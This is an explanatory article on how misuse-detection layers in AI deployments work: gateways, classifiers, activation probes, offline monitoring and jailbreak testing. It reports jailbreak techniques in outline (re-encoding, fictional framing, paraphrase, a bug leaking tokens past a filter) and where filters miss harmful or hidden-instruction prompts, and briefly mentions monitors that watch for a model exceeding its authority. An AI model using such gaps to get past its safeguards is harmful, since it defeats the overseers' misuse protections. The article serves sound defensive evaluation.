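# What misuse-detection layers in AI deployments can and cannot claim

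## The layers between a request and an AI system's answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions on almost any subject, and some of those answers could help a person do serious harm. The companies that sell access to the models therefore add filters and monitors. A misuse-detection layer is any component outside the model's training that inspects requests, answers or usage records for signs of misuse, meaning the use of the system to cause or prepare harm that the company's rules forbid. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the general approach "defense in depth," in which the company relies on several mechanisms together because no single one protects perfectly.

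Three parties are involved in a request to an AI system. The provider develops the model and offers access to it. The deployer builds a product or an internal tool on the provider's model, and the end user types the request. When somebody uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both provider and deployer.

A software company might offer its customers a coding assistant that runs on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. A customer pastes in server code and asks the assistant to look for security holes. The customer may maintain the server or may plan to break into it, and the request can be worded the same way in either case.

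### The deployer's gateway

The request first reaches the deployer's gateway, a service that carries all traffic to one or more models and lets the deployer apply rules and filters. The network company Cloudflare sells one, which its *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes as a proxy between the application and the providers that logs prompts and answers. The deployer decides whether to check prompts, answers or both, and whether the gateway should ignore, flag or block a hit. Microsoft offers a gateway rule that passes the text to a separate content-safety service and returns an error when that service detects harmful content. The deployer can add its own blocklists and extend the check to the outside tools that a model calls.

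A gateway can also log flagged content without blocking it. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*, the manual for a competing product, recommends running new rules in this detection-only mode until someone has checked the logs for false alarms, and then turning on enforcement. A deployer that says it has a content filter at the gateway may therefore be blocking flagged content or only logging it.

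The gateway's main advantage is that the deployer can usually tie a request to a known user through a login or a contract. But the gateway handles only the text that goes into and out of the model. The model's internal computation happens on machines the deployer normally doesn't control, other companies' traffic doesn't pass through the gateway, and an employee who opens a chatbot on a private account bypasses it.

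### The provider's input filter

The request next goes to a filter, a classifier that checks a request or an answer while the system is serving it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and here it is often a smaller language model. The filter can block the request or answer, flag it, or send it to a weaker model.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design from which Anthropic developed its later filters. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to permit and what to restrict. In their chemical-weapons example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers varied these by paraphrase and translation and trained the classifiers on the results. When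 a new kind of harm turns up, developers can edit the list and generate new training data. The researchers also trained the input filter to stop requests that try to set up a coded exchange, which a filter on the answer alone might miss.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filter on Fable 5 checks everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

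The input filter runs before the model has written an answer, and it has no way to check the circumstances behind a request. Both limits matter for the request about the server code. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, while allowing many easier searches. Which kind this is depends partly on what flaws the code contains, which may be unknown until the model has looked. For riskier work, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), Anthropic acknowledges that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A user can claim authorisation in the prompt, but the filter cannot verify it. Anthropic therefore blocks that class of request on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.

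### Refusal training

If the request passes the filter, it goes to the model, which providers train to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as the company's protections against cyber misuse of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September 2026.

Refusal training is a safeguard but not a detection layer, because it changes what the model tends to write without adding a component that inspects the exchange and reports on it. When the model refuses a request, nobody at the provider learns that the user made it unless some other component reads the refusal. The training also sends no alert when a prompt gets past it and the model writes the harmful answer.

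The difference also affects how to read a provider's test results. The jailbreak evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) test the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI notes that they measure only one layer of its protection. But the layers interact. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so a judgement about the account changes how the trained model behaves.

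### Checks on the model's activity and its answer

While the model composes its answer, the provider can also inspect the computation. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each token the network produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it would ordinarily use and discard. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In its simplest form, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe it, the probe computes

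p = σ(W·ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. One odd token could produce a spuriously high score, so the researchers average the scores over a sliding window of tokens during training. The probe adds very little cost because the model has already done most of the arithmetic.

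In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a more compute-intensive classifier and makes the final judgement. Since the first stage only escalates exchanges, it can be oversensitive without the user noticing. OpenAI added its own activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, the predecessor of Astra. A deployer's gateway cannot run such classifiers on a model it reaches through the provider's service, because the activations stay with the provider.

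The classifier that uses more compute reads the answer together with the request. Sharma and colleagues had used separate filters for the two, and the answer filter did not see the request. An answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful once the request shows what its words mean. Cunningham and colleagues therefore moved to an "exchange classifier", which assesses each stretch of the answer in the context of the conversation.

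These checks run while the text is appearing on the user's screen. At every token, the output filter of Sharma and colleagues estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the output when the estimate passes a threshold. The filter cannot take back text the user has already received.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the system by default reruns it on a less capable Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the substitute can still help ordinary users but cannot help malicious ones as much. Deployers who call the model from their own software must set this up themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the usual success code and a stop reason. Whether the coding assistant's customer sees a weaker answer, an explanation or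 an empty box depends on how the software company wrote its product.

Users may not be able to tell that a safeguard has acted. Fable 5's restrictions on work towards other frontier language models were at first invisible. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

OpenAI runs another set of classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions to look for the model exceeding its authority, whatever the user intended. A stop from these classifiers is not evidence that anyone misused the system, though a user could easily mistake it for a misuse block.

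### Storage, offline monitoring and the account

Offline monitoring reviews stored conversations after the system has answered, often across many requests from one account. It can catch misuse that a check on a single exchange would miss. One request to examine server code is unremarkable, but the same request about the servers of forty unrelated companies in a week would stand out. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two categories of such misuse: attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work, and larger operations such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion.

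All of this requires records to review. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for its most capable models. Many business customers objected because they had been working under zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after serving them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes a compromise in which the records can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of them, and any flags go to the customer's staff. The customer must then find people to work through the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

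Anthropic plans to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026 and has given eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until the scheme is ready. Anthropic also argues that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it immediately is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse, which implies that the interim arrangement could miss some of it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced its own system for monitoring without retention, Private Safety Processing.

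People do much of the work after an exchange is flagged. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read the exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it or find that the user has broken the rules. OpenAI may then disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview, adds milder measures such as warnings and temporarily reduced access. Clifford also notes that monitoring reveals new vulnerabilities, which the provider can use to improve its filters.

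Offline monitoring flags an answer too late to withhold it. It covers only the traffic that one provider can examine, so if a person divides a project between two providers, each sees only part of it. The provider's sanctions also apply to accounts, and in the running example the account that Anthropic can suspend is probably the software company's. Suspending it would cut off every user of the coding assistant. The deployer holds the login that identifies the particular customer.

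### Jailbreaks, and three claims about the layers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to give help its safeguards were meant to withhold. OpenAI's system card uses the word for prompts designed to get around refusal training, while Anthropic uses it for prompts that bypass any of a model's safeguards, including filters. If a model complies with a prompt but a filter stops the answer, the prompt has succeeded as a jailbreak in OpenAI's sense but not in Anthropic's. The wider sense is more useful for judging a deployment because it takes into account whether the help reached the user.

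A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on this kind because the attacker they consider is a non-expert trying to carry out a long scientific process. This attacker needs detailed help at many steps and cannot check whether it is right, so a jailbreak that unlocks a single answer is of limited use.

The threshold for a "universal" jailbreak varies by study. Sharma and colleagues gave their testers ten forbidden questions and looked for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and the same half-detail standard. They counted success on more than five as a "high-risk vulnerability" and reserved "universal" for attacks that succeeded on all eight. Two reports of "no universal jailbreak" may therefore describe different findings.

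Different claims about these layers need different kinds of evidence. The prevention claim, that the layers stop jailbreaks, needs adversarial tests of the complete deployed system, with the questions, the attackers' effort and the threshold for success all stated. The attribution claim, that the layers show who is behind misuse, needs records from outside the conversation that connect an account to a person or an organisation. Neither claim supports the other, since a filter can stop a request without anybody learning who sent it.

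The claim that a system is certifiably safe requires a stated standard, evidence that the system meets it in a particular setting, and confirmation from a body other than the maker. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for models that could cause severe harm, OpenAI assesses how likely such harm is in deployment, taking safeguards into account. That assessment is not certification, because OpenAI is evaluating its own product.

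## How a filter decides, and what its errors cost

All three claims depend on filters, which let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, such as a student's question about cells. Developers largely determine how often each mistake happens before anyone uses the system, when they write the policy, choose the training examples and set the score at which the filter acts.

### From a written policy to a threshold

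When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's biology filter sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution, its plain-language list of rules, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. The developers then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful content and on professional research that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

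Hardly anybody asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent, so a log of real conversations would contain few examples for training a filter. Developers can get around this shortage by training on synthetic examples, as Anthropic does. But a language model writes those examples, and people may phrase their requests differently.

Training produces a program that gives each exchange a score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone then has to pick the threshold, the score above which the filter acts. For *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained a linear probe of the kind described earlier and ran it at two thresholds. At 0.5, it caught 71.2% of jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless ones. At 0.9, it caught 59.5% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. A vendor can therefore raise a detection rate by more than ten points just by lowering the threshold,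 without improving the filter, so a detection rate quoted without its false positive rate is nearly meaningless.

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm only if the filter is calibrated for the traffic it sees, so that nine in ten exchanges scoring 0.9 are harmful. Harmful prompts made up 47% of Fomin's data. Few deployers see a share anywhere near that high, so the same score would usually mean a much smaller chance of harm in their traffic.

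### What Fable 5's cyber filters are meant to catch

Providers rarely publish the policy behind a filter in enough detail for outsiders to tell an error from an intended block. Fable 5's cyber filters are an exception. After restoring access to the model in July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
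|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data off its owner's devices | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
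| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The categories reflect how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as methods for evading antivirus software, but it prohibits them because they turn up so often in real attacks. The ordinary work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, falls into the second category, and Fable 5 is supposed to block it.

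When the filter blocks an honest penetration tester, the block is correct under the written policy but a false alarm if the aim is to identify people who mean harm. A figure for a filter's errors is hard to interpret unless its publisher states which of these two standards it used.

The list also names things the cyber filters do not cover, including fraud and scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, web scraping, automated purchasing, and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers handle some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. The filters also don't cover prompts that get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, because Anthropic publishes those instructions itself. An online marketplace mainly concerned with fraudulent sellers would get little protection from these filters, even if they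 detected cyber misuse well.

### The safety margin and the weaker model

The "large fraction" of low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocks belongs to its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a filter is deliberately set to block. Wherever the developers draw the line, the filter will misjudge some requests near it. If they draw it well within the range of harmless requests, most of the misjudged requests will be harmless and fewer dangerous ones will pass. Anthropic's second reason for the margin is that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the line may reach only requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

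Users noticed when harmless questions were flagged. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and was switched to the weaker model. The question got a normal answer a little later. Blocking a bypass can also increase false positives. When Anthropic retrained the cyber filter in June to block a reported bypass, the new version flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

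At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, including those who never mention biology or computer security. For a biologist using the model that week, almost every question about work would have gone to the weaker model.

These errors do less harm when a flagged request is rerouted to another model than when it is refused. The substitute has to be weak in the subject that was flagged, and Anthropic now uses different substitutes for different subjects. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that in the benchmark tests for the September 2026 release, Opus 4.8 usually took over cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 took over biology tasks. Opus 5 is better at cybersecurity than Opus 4.8, which may be why it doesn't receive those requests.

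The consequences of an error vary a great deal. On one benchmark of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. In a chat, a person may have trouble getting back to the stronger model after a filter switches them to a weaker one. Anthropic tells users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that the conversation stays on the weaker model until they change it back, and that the filter may fire again because the original request is still in the conversation. The weaker model has its own safeguards and can also block the request.

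### What changed in August and September

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked so it could release the model for other subjects without waiting for a better filter. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Safe biology requests are also hard to separate from dangerous ones. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse, and a request about that work could look much like one from a poisoner.

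The retrained filter cut biology-related reroutes by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. This mostly helped clinicians and people asking everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Professional researchers benefited little because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

Anthropic then changed its cyber policy as well. With Opus 5, it began to allow searches for flaws in source code, while still blocking searches in compiled programs. Fable 5.1 followed in September. In the earlier example, the customer who pastes server code into the coding assistant and asks for security holes should now get an answer from Fable 5.1 itself. A request for a working exploit would still go to an Opus model.

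In its summary of the September change, Anthropic claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Further down the announcement, it promises users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session, which is a different quantity. A filter intervenes less often when it gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but also when its owner allows something it used to block. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the drop comes from allowing the search for flaws, but it doesn't separate the two effects in the announcement.

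The 85% figure is also defined inconsistently. In August it referred to all biology-related reroutes, and in September to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither announcement gives a detection rate before and after the change. The figures are good evidence that users will see fewer blocks, but they can't show whether the filter now misses more of the requests it is meant to stop.

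Some users will need a different remedy because their legitimate work looks just like the work the filter is meant to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can make its models much harder for some life-science researchers to use, and it offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. Anthropic runs similar programmes for security professionals and biologists. These programmes add information the filter lacks about who is asking.

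### Why most alarms are false

Three numbers describe a filter's performance. The detection rate is the share of harmful items it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. All three vary with the kind of traffic, though the first two are often treated as properties of the filter. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful.

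Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful, and its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The numbers are invented, but a filter this good would look excellent in a sales brochure. On average it produces:

- harmful conversations caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- harmless conversations flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- precision: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94%

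More than 99 of every 100 flagged conversations are harmless. The general formula, with d for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate, is

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better detection barely raises precision. A filter that caught all ten harmful conversations would still have a precision of only 0.99%. Keeping the original detection rate but cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would raise precision to about 49%. Moving the unchanged filter to a service where misuse is a hundred times more common would have the same effect.

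For automatic blocking, a precision under 1% can be acceptable. The filter in the example inconveniences about 105 harmless users for each harmful conversation it stops. Most people would accept that trade if the harm is a step towards a biological weapon and the inconvenience is an answer from a slightly weaker model, but not if the harm is a rude limerick. The decision depends on how bad the harm is and how much inconvenience each false alarm causes, and setting a wide safety margin is a bet that the harm is much greater.

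If the provider accused every flagged user of being an attacker, it would be wrong about roughly 1,000 people and right about nine or ten, so it couldn't responsibly ban them all, report them to the police or tell their employers. To describe the results honestly, the provider would say that the filter flagged 1,009 conversations and that reviewers confirmed some smaller number as misuse, not that it "blocked 1,009 attacks".

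Repeated flags on one account are sometimes stronger evidence than a single flag, but the filter's errors on one account are rarely independent. A toxicology student will trip a biology filter every week for the same innocent reason, so the tenth flag adds little to the first. Evidence of a different kind, such as what the user did with the answers, adds more.

All of this assumes that someone knows the three inputs. The number of harmful conversations on a large service is unknown, because the filter and the reviewers find only some of them. A provider can estimate precision by having people read a sample of flagged conversations. To find out what the filter missed, the provider would have to have people read unflagged conversations too, and if only ten in a million are harmful, a reviewer could read thousands without finding one.

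### Products that recognised the disguise but missed the request

Independent measurements of commercial filters are scarce, and most are discouraging. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduces a test set called BELLS. It starts with 990 plain prompts, split equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, with the harmful ones covering eleven kinds of harm. The researchers then produced more than 5,000 disguised versions using three families of known jailbreaks: re-encodings of the text, fictional framings, and rewrites by another language model.

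In early 2025, they ran five specialised products on this set: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard, LLM Guard and LangKit. They also gave general-purpose models such as GPT-4 a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless.

LLM Guard caught none of the plain harmful requests in nine of the eleven categories, and one in thirty in each of the other two. Prompt Guard missed every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But LLM Guard caught about 80% of the disguised requests and Prompt Guard about 55%. (The paper's summary table reverses these results because its two column headings are swapped, as the breakdown by category makes clear.) Both products had apparently learned to recognize jailbreaks but learned very little about what makes a request dangerous. They also did badly at telling harmless questions from harmful ones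 when both were disguised, and failed on simple re-encodings of the text.

The makers of these two products offer them mainly as detectors of jailbreaks and similar attacks, and a model with good refusal training may decline a plain harmful request on its own. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in real use has to deal with whatever arrives. Both positions are reasonable, but a deployer who installs either product believing it screens for dangerous content is mistaken. The other products did better on plain requests. NeMo, which ran GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt, caught every plain request in the weapons category but also flagged about 19% of harmless prompts. Lakera caught 63% of those requests and flagged about 10% of harmless prompts.

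The general-purpose models performed best overall. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both plain and disguised harmful prompts and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, though it had a slight advantage because the researchers had used it to help label the data. The "bitter lesson" in the title is that general capability improved detection more than specialised design did. However, models didn't always refuse prompts they recognised as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its own classification on up to 30% of prompts, which is a practical argument for checking prompts in a separate step.

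The products and models tested are now old, the researchers had no access to the filters that Anthropic and other large providers run in-house, and BELLS covers only single text prompts. The results are therefore a poor guide to what any particular filter does today, but they show that headline scores, including the benchmark's own, can mislead. The BELLS score gives half its weight to avoiding false positives, so a filter that never flags anything gets 0.5 out of 1. LLM Guard scored 0.70 while missing almost every plain harmful request.

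LLM Guard flagged none of the 330 harmless prompts, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 9,000 false alarms. Showing that a filter's rate is below the 0.1% used in the worked example takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives.

### The same request in other words

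A filter that responds to meaning should give nearly the same score to two phrasings of one question. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference) checked this for five classifiers from five vendors: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, they rejected paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts at rates from 5% to 92%, depending on the classifier.

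Those rates are much higher than ordinary users would encounter, because the prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections that researchers built from harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A typical question asks how to "kill" a stuck computer process. Still, the rates vary enormously between products, and questions like these are common in medicine, security and crime fiction.

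Punjabi then tried to control false alarms by setting a separate threshold for each prompt from the scores of its paraphrases. This method gives a mathematical guarantee on the false positive rate, provided that harmless paraphrases are statistically interchangeable. After calibration, the classifiers rejected 11–23% of harmless content, and detection on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

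Four of the five caught only 10–14% of the harmful requests and still rejected harmless ones at roughly the same rate, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a request was harmful. Llama Guard 4 still caught 42%, which Punjabi takes as a sign that it had learned to rely on more than wording. The demanding calibration method may explain part of the drop, so the audit doesn't prove that the other four are useless at their default settings. But it does suggest that their high detection rates came partly from flagging anything that sounded alarming.

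Developers can train filters to score paraphrases more consistently. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), researchers did this with six open-source filters. Variation across paraphrases fell by about 58%, calibration improved by up to 40%, and benchmark accuracy rose by only about 2.5%. Consistency and calibration seem to improve together.

### Why a vendor's figure does not carry over

Vendors usually test a filter on examples set aside from the same datasets used to train it. Fomin's study, from an ICLR 2026 workshop, measured how much this inflates the results. It combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, from ordinary office emails to jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. Fomin first tested the probe in the usual way. He then retrained it without one dataset, tested it on that dataset, and repeated this for every dataset.

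The study reports its overall result as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The filter's AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on the test that left out whole datasets, which means it put 88 pairs in every thousand in the wrong order instead of 4. The gap appeared on all four language models for which Fomin made the comparison, and it was twice as large on the smallest.

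The most telling case for a deployer may be the emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, all of which count as harmless. The probe flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had trained on none. A company that relied on the first figure when putting this filter in front of an email assistant would get more than twenty times as many false alarms as it expected. Leaving HarmBench, a widely used test set, out of the training data also worsened detection, and the probe caught only 43% of the set's harmful requests.

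A likely explanation is that the filter partly learns to recognise where a prompt came from. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this test, leaving 17. Of these, 11 contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of them, such as the layout of an email, also indicates whether the prompt is harmful. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify a prompt's source from the language model's internal activity, and it was right between 86% and 97% of the time, depending on the representation. But removing 14 features that looked like such shortcuts hardly changed the results, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close it.

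The study also ran existing guardrails on the same data, and their results depended heavily on what kind of attack they faced.

| Kind of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 (8B) asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Instructions hidden in documents caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

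A vendor could truthfully advertise that Llama Guard catches 97% of harmful requests, but it would catch only 27% for a deployer whose assistant reads outside documents. Even on plain harmful requests, the newer Llama Guard 4 fell short of 97% in BELLS, catching between 43% and 87% depending on the category.

The last column is also a reason to be careful with the advice to ask a general-purpose model for a verdict. Fomin tried four wordings of the request to the model, and the share of hidden instructions it detected ranged from 11% to 93%. With the wording that detected the most, the model also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts overall, and 91% of one set of harmless emails. Fomin used a small model, and GPT-4 might have varied less. But whoever writes the request is in effect choosing a threshold, perhaps without realising it.

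A filter's precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful, so it would not carry over from a test set to a deployer's traffic even if the filter's two error rates did. In a test set like Fomin's, where 47% of the prompts are harmful, the filter from the worked example would have a precision of 99.9%. On the service with ten harmful conversations in a million, its precision is 0.94%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse guide, because a filter that never flagged anything on that service would be 99.999% accurate.

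Deployers can measure some of this themselves. The detection-only mode that Kong recommends lets them count how often a filter would have fired on their own traffic. If staff then read a random sample of the flagged conversations, they can estimate precision. Where misuse is rare, the flag rate is also close to the false positive rate. The detection rate is harder to measure because there are too few real harmful requests to estimate it from. The deployer has to plant test requests that match its own users' language, subjects and document formats, and see how many the filter catches. The result applies to requests like the planted ones, and is much weaker evidence of how the filter would perform against a person who keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

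## What jailbreak tests show about prevention

The result of a jailbreak test depends heavily on who plays the attacker. A filter that stops people who copy prompts from a forum may not stop a specialist who spends a month trying to get past it.

### Which attacker each test stands for

The simplest test runs a fixed set of known attacks. For Scale AI's *Fortress*, experts wrote more than 1,000 prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. This kind of test simulates someone who finds a prompt online and pastes it in. It is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but developers can train on any prompt that becomes public, so Scale AI has published only 500 of the Fortress prompts. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons also says that organisations often assemble their attack collections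 informally, so they test against different attacks and have trouble justifying their coverage to an auditor.

In an automated search, a program produces the attacks. This kind of test represents an attacker with some money and good software but not much skill. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI used such a search to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and covered attack patterns that human testers alone would not have reached. Some programs prepare every attack in advance, while others adjust their attacks based on the model's answers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues note in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that adjusting costs much more but can work better against well-defended models, where prepared attacks tend to stop making progress.

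Paid expert red-teaming simulates an attack by a skilled person with a reason to persist. OpenAI also brought in outside experts for GPT-5.6 to try creative attacks that automated testing might miss. The results depend on who the experts are and how long they work, so a claim based on them is hard to use without that information.

A bounty offers money to outsiders who can jailbreak a model, and its participants represent motivated attackers of mixed ability. Few bounties are open to everyone. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept the developer's grading against criteria they can't see. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood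 outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade a finding as minor. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay. Because the weapons programmes can keep a successful jailbreak secret indefinitely, the absence of published jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

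Anthropic reported that its 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also reported more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. These results come from different experiments on different systems.

The hours come from a bounty in which Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. They estimate that 183 people actively took part. From usage logs, they estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so "more than 3,000" reflects the low end of the range. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine described jailbreaks that got answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got answers to all ten.

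One other report did seem to answer all ten, because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter fired. The researchers attribute this to the deployment, not the classifier, which is fair if the question is how well the classifier judges text. But a real attacker would have received those tokens, so the error counts against any claim about the deployed system.

The filter in the bounty was also too strict for a commercial product. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

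An improved version produced the drop from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals on Claude.ai by only 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The researchers tested it with an automated set of attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons, keeping only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. The 86% and 4.4% figures come from 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the filter's training. Nobody spent 3,000 hours attacking this version, so Anthropic had no evidence that a usable filter could resist a large crowd. It had evidence only that a nearly unusable filter did so and that a usable one resisted a fixed set of attacks.

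The 86% also depends on the choice of attacks. A model with only its refusal training gave harmful answers to about 14% of a random sample of prompts from the bounty. Even a model with no safety training did so for only about 16%, probably because participants had altered the questions so much that the answers no longer contained what the grader checked for. Neither 86% nor 14% is the share of real-world attacks that would succeed against an unguarded model.

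### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues filled part of the gap in January 2026 by having people attack four filters that were all permissive enough to use. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on all eight.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in this testing | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
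|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design, with a probe as the first stage | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Once the 2025 design ran at a realistic strictness, participants broke it completely four times, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Anthropic also mentions one universal jailbreak found through a bounty on the first generation, presumably in a later round than the one Sharma and colleagues describe.

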